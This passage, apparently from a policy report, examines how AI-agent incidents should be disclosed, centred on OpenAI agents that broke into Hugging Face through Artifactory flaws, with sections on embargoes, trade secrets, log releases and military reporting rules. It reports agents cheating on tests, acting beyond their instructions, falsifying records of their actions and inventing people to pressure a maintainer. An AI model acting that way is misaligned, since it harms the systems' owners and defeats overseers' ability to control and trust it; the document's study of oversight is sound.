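OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, the prompts, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, longer than Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

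The agreement did not cover several important subjects, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the affected systems, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. They checked the model report's fields about the agents fairly thoroughly but hardly touched those about the operator.

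Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems directly. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers caught the analysis agents making mistakes and describing malicious behaviour too charitably. They saw no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have noticed it.

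OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say they considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

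A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has. The NTSB can subpoena records, and although it lets manufacturers help establish the facts, it writes its own conclusions. That would be a better model for the most serious AI incidents, because even an honest investigator has a reason to be polite if they need the operator's permission to return.

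Investigations on that scale would be excessive for most incidents. METR itself suggests starting with a narrow investigation to establish the basic facts, because finding the root cause could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has also worked on a review of Anthropic's incidents and was discussing one with AISI. Governments would be unwise to depend on a single nonprofit to check so many operators, particularly one that relies on good relations with those operators.

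An authority can check ordinary cases with less work. It can compare the operator's account with the victim's logs, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence on 20 July, and read a random sample of the runs the operator considers harmless. If AISI had missed out-of-scope actions in five of the 112 runs it considered clean, an inspector who read 30 of those runs would have had about an 80% chance of picking at least one of the five. Reading 30 long transcripts carefully is still a lot of work, but far less than Wijk and colleagues had to do.

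## What may be kept secret, and for how long?

An operator often has a good reason to withhold some details of an incident, but rarely has one for hiding that it happened. For example, publishing a software flaw before it is repaired would help other attackers, but the operator can still announce that its agent entered somebody's system. Reasons for secrecy differ in which details they cover and when they stop applying. At present, the operator usually decides what to withhold, even when the details might embarrass it. State operations may also be classified under separate rules.

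### Unrepaired software flaws

Security researchers handle new flaws through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and they publish the details once customers can install it. The agreed delay is an *embargo*. It normally has an end date, because otherwise a maker could put off the repair indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes technical details 30 days after the repair. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, usually allows 45 days.

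Repairs can be much faster than this. According to a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), GitHub's security researchers reported a set of flaws in 7-Zip, a file-compression program, on 21 April. The developers released a repair on 27 April, and the researchers published their analysis on 22 May, which gave users 25 days to update before the details were public.

OpenAI followed the usual practice after its agents exploited JFrog's Artifactory software. It reported the first flaw to JFrog privately on 6 July and others later. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced the repair on 27 July, 21 days after the first report. JFrog's cloud customers received the repair automatically, but customers running their own copies had to install it.

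The embargo didn't stop OpenAI from disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. A week later, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the flawed software had since been confirmed as Artifactory, and that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

Customers still couldn't tell which of the eight flaws the agents had used, and it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reports that neither company had confirmed it. Administrators tend to hurry to fix a flaw when they know that someone is exploiting it. The public record for one flaw credited to an OpenAI researcher is MITRE's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026). On 27 July CISA marked that flaw as having no known exploitation. If the agents had used it, CISA's marking was wrong and gave customers less reason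 to hurry. They may not have used it, since JFrog reserved the record's number in April. Either company could have settled the question in a sentence, without explaining how the flaw worked.

An embargo should cover how to exploit a flaw but not the operator's own conduct. The flaw's finder and the software's maker can agree on the end date, with a body like CERT/CC to settle disputes. If the operator never tells the maker, as happened with RubyGems, the embargo has no purpose because nobody is preparing a fix.

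### Details that others could copy

Attackers can start exploiting a flaw within days, even after it has been fixed. JFrog fixed another serious Artifactory flaw on 28 August, and SC Media reports that the research group watchTowr had seen attackers using it by 1 September. According to The Stack, OpenAI had not mentioned this flaw in its technical report, and nobody had said how it was found. Someone had published working attack code, but attackers could also have compared the old and new versions of the software to see what had changed.

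Attackers took longer to exploit the flaw in MITRE's record. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 11 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). That was 46 days after the record appeared and 16 days after OpenAI's report. Wiz's *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere* describes attackers combining it with two other Artifactory flaws. The order of events fits the theory that published detail helps attackers, but it can't show which publication helped them, because the repair, the public record and OpenAI's report were all available by then.

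Much of the danger probably comes from the repair, which a maker can't keep secret from its customers. Withholding other details mainly slows less skilled attackers while customers update. A 30-day wait after the repair, like Project Zero's, seems reasonable for software that customers install themselves. OpenAI published its technical report 30 days after JFrog announced its repair, but OpenAI had already presented a detailed reconstruction at Black Hat nine days after the announcement.

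The wait can be shorter when the victim runs the affected system, as Hugging Face does. By 28 July, 15 days after the attack ended, it had published its own technical timeline. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that the timeline included lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, whereas OpenAI's later report was almost all text. Hugging Face was also the right party to decide whether to publish such details, because an operator shouldn't publish a way into someone else's servers without asking.

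Some methods don't depend on a software flaw and so have no repair date. For instance, one of AISI's agents invented people to pressure a volunteer maintainer. Operators should describe such methods in general terms as soon as they can, because other volunteers can't watch for methods they don't know about.

### The identity and data of affected parties

Operators should never publish personal data that an agent has copied. They shouldn't publish stolen passwords either, though doing so does much less harm once the owners have changed them. A company that an agent broke into should normally decide whether the operator names it, since it may not want the breach to be public. Its customers may still have a separate legal right to be told.

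OpenAI named Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal in its report but called one other service Organization 1. OpenAI's agents used a customer's account there, and OpenAI found no sign of damage to the service itself, so leaving out the name seems fair to the service. But the agents also put files in the account that anyone could download. Anyone who downloaded one would need to know the service and the account to check their computer. An operator should name a victim when other people need the name to protect themselves and the operator can't reach them another way.

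It is harder to see why an operator would withhold a date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* notes that Anthropic did not disclose when Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, only that its earliest incident dated from April. Anyone whose computer ran the package would need the date to look for signs of it.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law protects it for as long as it stays secret, so this reason for withholding information has no set end date. It is also the easiest reason to apply too broadly, since almost anything about how a developer trains or tests a model might interest a competitor.

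Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI limited their direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. For the same reason, it removed some figures and some information about how it had trained and used its internal model. A competitor might be able to train a similar model on long samples of reasoning, so the limit on quotations has some commercial basis.

The case for withholding the prompt is weaker. Forlini reports that OpenAI left it out of the technical report and did not respond to a question about it. Wijk and colleagues did describe the important part, an instruction to use one intended flaw, with any other method counting as failure. The agents therefore broke an explicit instruction. The public needs to know that to judge the incident, and disclosing it gives competitors very little.

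California's SB 53 has a sensible rule for the safety documents it makes developers publish. A developer may remove trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete version for five years. The same rule would work for incident accounts. An outside reader should check the removals against the complete version, because people who see only the published version can't tell whether a removal hides a secret or a mistake.

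### Police investigations and national security

Police sometimes ask a victim to stay quiet so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence or disappear. California's breach law allows a company to delay notices to residents while a law enforcement agency thinks they would interfere with a criminal investigation. US health-privacy rules are stricter about time. A spoken request from an official can delay a notice for at most 30 days, and a longer delay requires a written statement specifying its length.

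The SEC's rule for public companies sets a higher bar. A company may delay its filing only if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The rule's best feature is that companies can't approve their own delays. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary cases involving national security, the Attorney General can add up to another 60, for a maximum of 120 days. Any further delay needs an order from the SEC.

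Keeping an incident secret to protect an investigation makes less sense once an operator has admitted that its agent was responsible, because there is no unknown suspect to warn. Hugging Face had alerted the FBI, according to The Indian Express, and still announced the break-in when it did not know who was behind it. If police are investigating the operator itself, any request for delay should come from them.

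### Legal exposure

An operator that expects a lawsuit will want to say as little as possible. OpenAI says its outside lawyers retained CrowdStrike, a security company, and other experts to assist them. US companies often have their lawyers hire the experts for an investigation because this can keep the experts' analysis out of court. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

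These rules protect legal advice and work done for a lawsuit, and can do so indefinitely, but they don't protect the underlying facts. The security firm in the bookshop example could keep its lawyer's opinion of the case private permanently, but that doesn't justify hiding from the wholesaler that the firm's agent copied 400 records.

### Reports filed with governments

A regulator can keep an incident report secret for much longer than any of these reasons would justify. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public-records law and sets no end date for the exemption. Before the state passes a report to another public body, it must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The developer may still publish the same facts itself.

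From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, which will contain only anonymised, combined information. Anonymising reports works well in aviation, where thousands of reports a year make it hard to identify any one airline. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful description of a single incident would often reveal the developer, and the office may publish little more than a count.

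The EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect confidential information in the reports they receive, and it doesn't provide for an annual summary like California's. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the German wiki. None of the reasons above clearly justifies keeping that date secret, and without it the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly.

A time limit would improve both systems. The authority could publish each report after a year, withholding only passages that the developer showed still needed protection. A year is long enough to fix almost any flaw and contact almost any victim.

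### The dispute over agent logs

On 25 July Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release its agents' "traces", the step-by-step logs of their reasoning and actions, so that all researchers could study them. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* explains that a company can report what it believes happened, but traces would show more directly how the agents understood their task and changed tactics. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report.

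OpenAI has released extracts but apparently not the full logs. In its Black Hat talk, it showed some of the messages the agents sent each other, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had not put the new information from the talk in a blog post or written report. The August report quoted a short message from May, in which an agent asked for a missing file, and added a made-up example. Forlini points out that the report left out the messages shown at Black Hat. The public therefore got most of its direct evidence from the passages that Wijk and colleagues were allowed to quote.

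Outsiders learned things from those transcripts that they could not have learned from a timeline of the attack. Greenblatt says that the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test within four hours. They attacked Hugging Face because they expected a further check on how they had got their answers, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If so, the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions but seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning, a useful finding for anyone building a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning.

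Anthropic withheld its logs for a different reason. On 30 July it said that it could not release most transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations, but promised to release a lightly redacted one from the Mythos 5 incident within a week. It announced that release in its assessment of 9 September, almost five weeks late if the transcript had not already been released. Anthropic had also said it would work to publish the other transcripts when it could, but it announced no others in the assessment.

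The wait may have been worthwhile if Anthropic used it to protect the security company that the model broke into. Still, the release shows that redaction is possible in at least some cases. Redacting an account of Claude Opus 4.7's attack would be harder, because descriptions of the company's website and database could identify it even if its name were removed.

Other researchers can now test Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos 5 incident against the transcript, but only outsiders invited by OpenAI can test that company's explanation against its full logs.

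Delangue's request goes too far if it covers every transcript. Many run to millions of words and contain stolen passwords, private data and working attacks. A random sample would be more practical. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read contained falsified entries, so 30 chosen at random would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of these. An outsider should draw the sample, since a developer could leave out the worst examples.

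### What withholding costs

While an operator keeps its logs private, the public must rely on the operator's reading of them, which may be wrong. In July Anthropic accepted Mythos 5's statement that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. By September it had found several places where the model saw evidence that it was online and reasoned that this didn't matter, because the same step would succeed in a simulation too. It also showed the outputs from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system.

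If Anthropic had released the full transcript in July, outside researchers might have raised the same doubts weeks earlier. Its July post quoted some of the model's reasoning, but a few lines chosen by the operator are a poor basis for judging a run that lasted many hours.

The public mostly needs to know what went wrong, how often and for how long. An operator can usually publish that without explaining how to repeat the attack, so it doesn't have to trade public understanding directly against security. If the information can't be published without giving attackers instructions, someone independent should read the withheld part and say whether it changes the conclusion.

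### A layered arrangement

The table gives each audience what it can use, and combines the deadlines proposed earlier with the limits on secrecy above.

| Who receives it | When | What they receive | What the operator may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Within 24 hours | Everything relevant to its own systems, accounts and data | Other victims' names and data |
| Maker of flawed software | As soon as the operator identifies the flaw | Full technical details | Victims' names and data |
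| Authority, in confidence | Short notice within 72 hours; full report within 30 days | All the relevant facts, including names, flaws and prompts | Legal advice |
| Trusted investigator, for serious incidents | As soon as the agents are contained | Unredacted logs, and staff who are free to talk | Legal advice, and personal data the investigator doesn't need |
| Public, first notice | Within 15 days of confirmation | Whose agent it was, the dates, the effects and whether the danger is over | Flaw details, and names of victims who object |
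| Public, full account | Usually 30 days after the repair | The prompt, the causes, missed warnings and a sample of logs | Trade secrets and personal data, with each removal marked and explained |

A maker shouldn't be able to postpone the full account forever by never fixing the flaw. After 90 days, the operator should publish everything except instructions for exploiting the flaw, and tell customers how to protect themselves without a fix.

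OpenAI came fairly close to this timetable in July and August. It fell short mainly in what it disclosed, leaving out the prompt and a sample of logs.

Developers have already let outside investigators see material withheld from the public. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review in March. It promised to update the review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. For the 2026 intrusions, Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and to let employees share confidential information. These terms are much better than the six days Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI.

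Each copy of the logs that an investigator takes away could be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Investigators can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive logs on the operator's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did, provided the operator can't delete or change the logs between visits.

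## How are military and intelligence operations that exceed their authority reported?

Governments usually report secret cyber operations only to a few people cleared to know about them, such as members of certain legislative committees, judges and independent commissioners. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom seems to have published a reporting rule for AI agents that exceed their scope in such operations. Both countries' general rules would cover many cases, but often only if an official first decides that what happened was illegal, damaging or an error. The owner of a system that an agent entered by mistake would probably never hear about it.

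No government is known to have admitted that an AI agent exceeded its authority in a secret operation. AISI's agents left their scope, but during a public body's test. The evidence therefore comes from the rules on reporting and from older automated systems that went further than anyone had approved.

To compare the rules, suppose a US military unit sends an AI agent to disable a server that a hostile state's hackers rent in a commercial data centre abroad. The agent disables that server and 40 others, one of which runs a hospital's appointment system.

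### Notice to Congress of military cyber operations

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a *sensitive military cyber operation*. This is an operation in which the armed forces intend an effect on a foreign terrorist organisation, or on a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also have a medium or high likelihood of damage to bystanders, political retaliation, unwanted detection, or a significant gain or loss of intelligence, or else actually cause medium or high collateral effects. The Secretary can add other operations.

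Even if officials had rated the data-centre operation as low risk, the wording about actual effects could still make it reportable because the agent disabled a hospital's server. If the agent had only copied files from the 40 extra servers, the department could argue that the collateral effects were low. Reporting under the section doesn't depend on whether the agent broke its orders, and the department makes the assessment itself.

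Some operations fall outside the section, including attacks on criminal gangs with no link to a state or a listed terrorist group, and training exercises held with the consent of every country where their *intended* effects will occur. Read literally, the exception for exercises would still apply if an agent escaped from a joint exercise into a country that had never agreed to take part, which is close to what happened in the commercial evaluations of 2026.

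The deadline runs from the operation, so it could pass before the unit knew about the hospital. The section has no rule for updating a notice. If someone discloses a sensitive operation without permission, the Secretary must ensure that the committees are notified immediately, but there is no equivalent rule for an operation that goes beyond its orders.

Congress has a second chance to learn of the operation at a quarterly briefing. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to cover military operations in cyberspace at these briefings, including clandestine ones, whether or not anyone has classed them as sensitive. However, an official could describe the operation accurately in a sentence without mentioning the other 40 servers.

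A neighbouring section requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses as a weapon any cyber capability that has passed a legal review. AI agents can write new tools during an operation. Those tools would not have been reviewed, so the section, read literally, would not cover them. The department could treat an agent and everything it writes as one capability, but its lawyers would then be approving tools before they were written.

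Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the 48-hour rule would not change the oversight of some operations that prepare for a later conventional attack. Congress rewrote the rule's definition of a covered operation in 2021, but it still includes only operations intended to have a cyber effect. Ali's objection therefore probably still applies to an AI agent that only gains access to a network and waits.

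### Covert action and illegal intelligence activity

A *covert action* is an operation meant to influence events abroad without the US government's role becoming apparent. The President must approve it in a written finding and normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. Clandestine military cyber operations generally count as traditional military activities rather than covert actions, so the data-centre case would be reported to the defence committees.

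If the CIA had run the operation as a covert action, the President would have to notify Congress of any "significant change" in it. A lawyer could argue that this means a change somebody decided to make, not an AI agent's mistake. Congress would have a better claim under another provision of the U.S. Code, which requires the President to ensure that the intelligence committees promptly receive a report of any illegal intelligence activity and of the steps taken to correct it. An AI agent that exceeded the President's finding arguably acted without the approval that made the operation lawful.

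In practice, though, "illegal" means contrary to US law. Spying almost always breaks the law of the country where it happens, so if foreign law counted, nearly all spying would have to be reported to the committees. Accidentally disabling a foreign hospital's server might not break any US law.

Broader reporting duties apply whether or not anything illegal happened. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the President to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and agency heads must tell them about any significant intelligence failure. The Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* also requires that the committees be briefed twice a year on each *controlled access program*, an intelligence programme with unusually tight limits on who may know about it. A conscientious agency would report an escaped AI agent under one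 of these provisions, but the agency that failed also decides whether the failure was significant.

### Internal reports and the surveillance court

The threshold for reporting is lowest inside the executive branch. Pentagon rules define a *questionable intelligence activity* as one that staff have reason to believe may break a law, an executive order or the department's own policies. An AI agent's actions outside its authorized scope would probably qualify even if they did no damage. Staff report these activities quarterly, or immediately in some cases, such as when an activity is serious or could harm foreign relations.

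Reports of operations that exceed their authority can reach the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel of up to five people whom the President chooses from outside the government. The rule for when to report is good, but few people receive the reports, since the board advises the President and has no duty to tell Congress. The board also deals only with intelligence activities, which may not include a military attack meant to disable a server.

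The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some intelligence surveillance, including surveillance that takes place in the United States or targets Americans. Under Rule 13 of the court's procedures, the government must immediately tell the judge in writing when it discovers that it has gone beyond the court's approval. It must explain what happened, what it has changed, and what it proposes to do with the information it obtained. This rule would apply to an agent that collected data outside a court order, but not to the data-centre operation, because no court approved it.

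The rule has already been applied to an automated system that exceeded its authority. The court let the National Security Agency (NSA) keep records of Americans' phone calls, on condition that it searched them only for numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. Starting in 2006, an automated process compared new records every day with a list of phone numbers and similar identifiers. As of January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, or 11%, had met the court's standard.

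The government told the court within days of Justice Department lawyers learning about the problem, and the court restricted the programme in March. The rule worked once the lawyers knew, but it took more than two and a half years for them to find out. The NSA explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, which resembles OpenAI's explanation of why its leaders missed what its staff had seen. The public saw the documents in September 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of the programme.

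### Britain's error reports

The United Kingdom gives people outside the agency more say in the decision. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and a judicial commissioner must normally both approve a warrant to hack computers for information. An agency that makes a *relevant error*, such as entering a computer the warrant does not cover, must report it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees these powers.

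The agency must investigate a possible error as quickly as is reasonably practicable. Once it has established that one occurred, the codes of practice under the Act give it ten working days to report the error. Its full report covers the cause, the material it obtained, any intrusion on other people and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat.

The test for telling the person affected is much stricter. The commissioner must tell them only if the error was serious and disclosure is in the public interest. An error is serious if it caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights alone is not enough. The commissioner then weighs the harm against matters such as national security and the agencies' ability to do their work. Anyone told of an error is also told of their right to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

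If a British agent had disabled the hospital's server, the hospital might well meet the harm test and still not be told, because telling it could expose the operation. But the commissioner, an independent judge, would at least have considered whether to tell it. The agency can make its case, but the commissioner decides.

The Act also requires the commissioner's annual report to give the number of relevant errors, the number of serious ones and how many people were told. Publishing error counts was already routine, and an earlier commissioner reported 998 errors involving communications data in 2014 and 1,199 in 2015. Most of these came from ordinary requests for phone and internet records, so they don't show how often hacking goes wrong. They do suggest that a government can publish a yearly total without exposing individual cases.

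The duty has two weaknesses. It was designed mainly for surveillance and hacking for information, and it may not cover a purely military operation meant to cause disruption. Also, the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, combines military and intelligence staff and works under several different laws.

The other weakness is that an agency can know about a problem for years before reporting it. A ten-day limit achieves little if nobody inside the agency will call the problem an error. In 2023 the tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had seriously failed to follow the rules on keeping and deleting people's data since late 2014. MI5 did not tell the commissioner until February 2019.

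Canada's electronic spy agency, the Communications Security Establishment, must report on its cyber operations abroad whether or not anyone decides that something went wrong. The agency needs ministerial authorisation for these operations. Within 90 days after an authorisation ends, it must give the minister a written report on the outcome, and an independent review body gets a copy. But an authorisation can last a year, so the formal report on an accident in its first week might arrive 15 months later.

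| Rule | Would an agent leaving its scope trigger it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US 48-hour notice | Only for certain targets, and if the risk or damage is high enough or the Secretary chooses | Defense Department |
| US covert action rules | If it amounts to a significant change in the operation | President |
| US reports of illegal intelligence activity | If it broke US law | President |
| US reports of questionable activity | Probably, if it was an intelligence activity | The agency's own staff |
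| US surveillance court | Yes, if the court had approved the surveillance | The government reports; the court can impose a remedy |
| UK error reports | Probably, if the agent was working under a hacking warrant | The agency reports; the commissioner decides whether to tell the victim |
| Canadian outcome reports | The operation is reportable anyway | The agency decides how much to include |

### Rules on military autonomy

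The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires careful testing and human judgement over the use of force, but it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion dates from the original directive of 2012. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the exclusion gave military programmers more flexibility to automate cyber operations and launch them quickly.

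The last known update kept the exclusion (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive also binds only the Defense Department and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, does not apply to the CIA.

An agent that picks its own next target raises the problem the directive was written to control, so the directive's exclusion of cyber tools matters more than it did when those tools mostly followed fixed instructions. Keeping cyber tools separate still makes some sense, since rules written for missiles may fit software badly.

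In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, so that AI systems respect the chain of command and "operational authorities" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The department does not appear to have published the update by early December. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His examples, reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, were mine-hunting and missile defence, so the update may not change the cyber exclusion.

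The memorandum also calls for a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements". Either could cover agents that exceed their limits, but the published text gives little sign that they do. It defines "AI incident response" in terms of AI systems that perform badly or lose data, which fits an attack on an AI system better than an attack carried out by one. The term doesn't appear outside its definition.

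The military expects to give AI more initiative. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine covers targeting in general, but in a cyber operation, a person who merely monitors an agent could easily learn of an out-of-scope action only after the agent had finished it.

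### Bills in Congress

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to addressing the problem. The bill would class AI as high-consequence if the AI supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. A very senior official would have to approve each such use in writing, after checks that included the system's logs and shutdown procedures. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category of use.

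Congress would learn from that notice that the military was about to use such agents, not that one had gone wrong. The bill's definition of a *covered incident* does include "unauthorized autonomous action", but only when the behaviour poses a significant risk and nobody has already disclosed it to the Pentagon. This wording suggests that contractors would have to tell the department about their models. Such reports would be useful because a developer may see a behaviour in testing before a military unit sees it in the field, but they would not by themselves inform Congress.

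The House's annual defence bill is broader. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents that arise from testing or operating AI in the Defense Department. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law-firm alert, calls the programme the first of its kind and notes that it provides for protected disclosures but leaves other details vague. If "incident" means a system that stopped working, the programme might not cover an agent that operated effectively against the wrong target.

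The same bill would require new policies for AI that influences decisions about the use of force, and a revision of Directive 3000.09. Whether these changes would apply to cyber operations could depend on whether the Pentagon considers disabling a server a use of force.

Neither proposal is close to certain. The House committee approved the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. But on 30 June the House voted down the terms for debating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee's version includes a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill still seemed unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's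 *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* covered plans for a new military command for autonomous warfare.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known automated operation that spread beyond its target. It was not AI, but its designers had to write its limits into the code because nobody could steer it closely once it was inside an isolated plant. It did physical damage only when it found the right industrial equipment, and it was set to stop spreading on a date in June 2012.

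Those limits contained the damage fairly well but the spread poorly. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security company, found Stuxnet in June 2010 after a customer in Iran complained about computers that kept restarting. By the end of September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 countries.

People still disagree about how Stuxnet spread beyond its target, the Iranian nuclear plant at Natanz. In 2012, the *New York Times* journalist David Sanger reported, citing anonymous officials, that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that a programming error had let it escape from the plant. Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, which suggests instead that Stuxnet spread on its way to Natanz. If so, it spread because of how it was delivered, not because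 of a later mistake. A proper investigation could have settled the question, but if there was one, it has stayed secret.

Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation. The public doesn't know what the congressional committees knew about the spread, or when they knew it. The US Department of Homeland Security published warnings about Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, so one part of the government was helping companies defend themselves against software that another part had reportedly made. The oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet in its systems but that it had caused no damage. One of its managers told the *Wall Street Journal* that he didn't think the government "even realized how far it had spread".

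The best-known official proceeding was about the leak. James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to FBI agents investigating the disclosures, and President Obama pardoned him three months later.

### The case for secrecy, and its limits

Governments have good reasons not to announce these operations. If a hostile intelligence service learns when an agent was in its network, it can search the records from that period, identify the tools and look for them elsewhere. A government that admits to one operation could therefore lose its access to a dozen other networks, and might expose a human source who helped get the agent in.

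Admitting to an intrusion can also provoke retaliation, because a government that would have quietly tolerated it may feel forced to respond once its citizens know who did it. Deniability lets both sides do nothing, which is sometimes the best available outcome.

These arguments are much stronger for the intended target than for a bystander such as the hospital. The hospital is not an adversary, and it needs to know that one of its servers is compromised, but not why. A national cybersecurity agency could tell the hospital about signs of an intrusion and explain how to clean up, as such agencies already do when the intruder is a criminal or a foreign spy.

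If a hospital later discovered that an incomplete warning came from the government that had broken in, other organisations might start to distrust the agency's warnings. The agency might also unintentionally point investigators towards the wrong culprit. Still, an incomplete warning is usually better for the hospital than none.

Secrecy can also cause escalation. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had been helping them. An out-of-scope agent's attack could also be blamed on the wrong country, especially if the agent attacked one country through servers in another, and the state that sent it might be the only one able to correct the mistake.

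None of this justifies keeping the facts from cleared overseers, who exist so that someone outside the operation knows them. Overseers often learn late for reasons that have little to do with protecting a source, such as poor technical understanding or reluctance to admit a problem, as happened with the NSA's phone records and MI5's data.

### Telling another government

A state could warn another government in confidence instead of making a public statement. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Although they were bitter rivals, both were willing to send an embarrassing message to avoid a misunderstanding.

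Similar channels exist for cyber incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents and to set up a direct telephone line between senior officials. The UN opened a global directory of national contacts in 2024. In a useful message, the sender might say only which systems the software had reached, how to stop it, and that the effect on those systems was unintended.

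A state that warned another government about a stray agent would take a real risk, because that government could publish the message or use it to find the rest of the operation. Such a warning is therefore most realistic when the agent strays into an ally or a neutral country. A state would probably warn an adversary only if it thought silence was more dangerous, for instance if the agent had reached a power station.

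In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace, which the UN General Assembly then called on states to follow. None of the norms covers admitting to an operation that went wrong. One is that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure contrary to their legal obligations, but the word "intentionally" excludes most accidents. Another is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, but a state can't ask for help with an attack it hasn't noticed. States should also encourage responsible reporting of software flaws.

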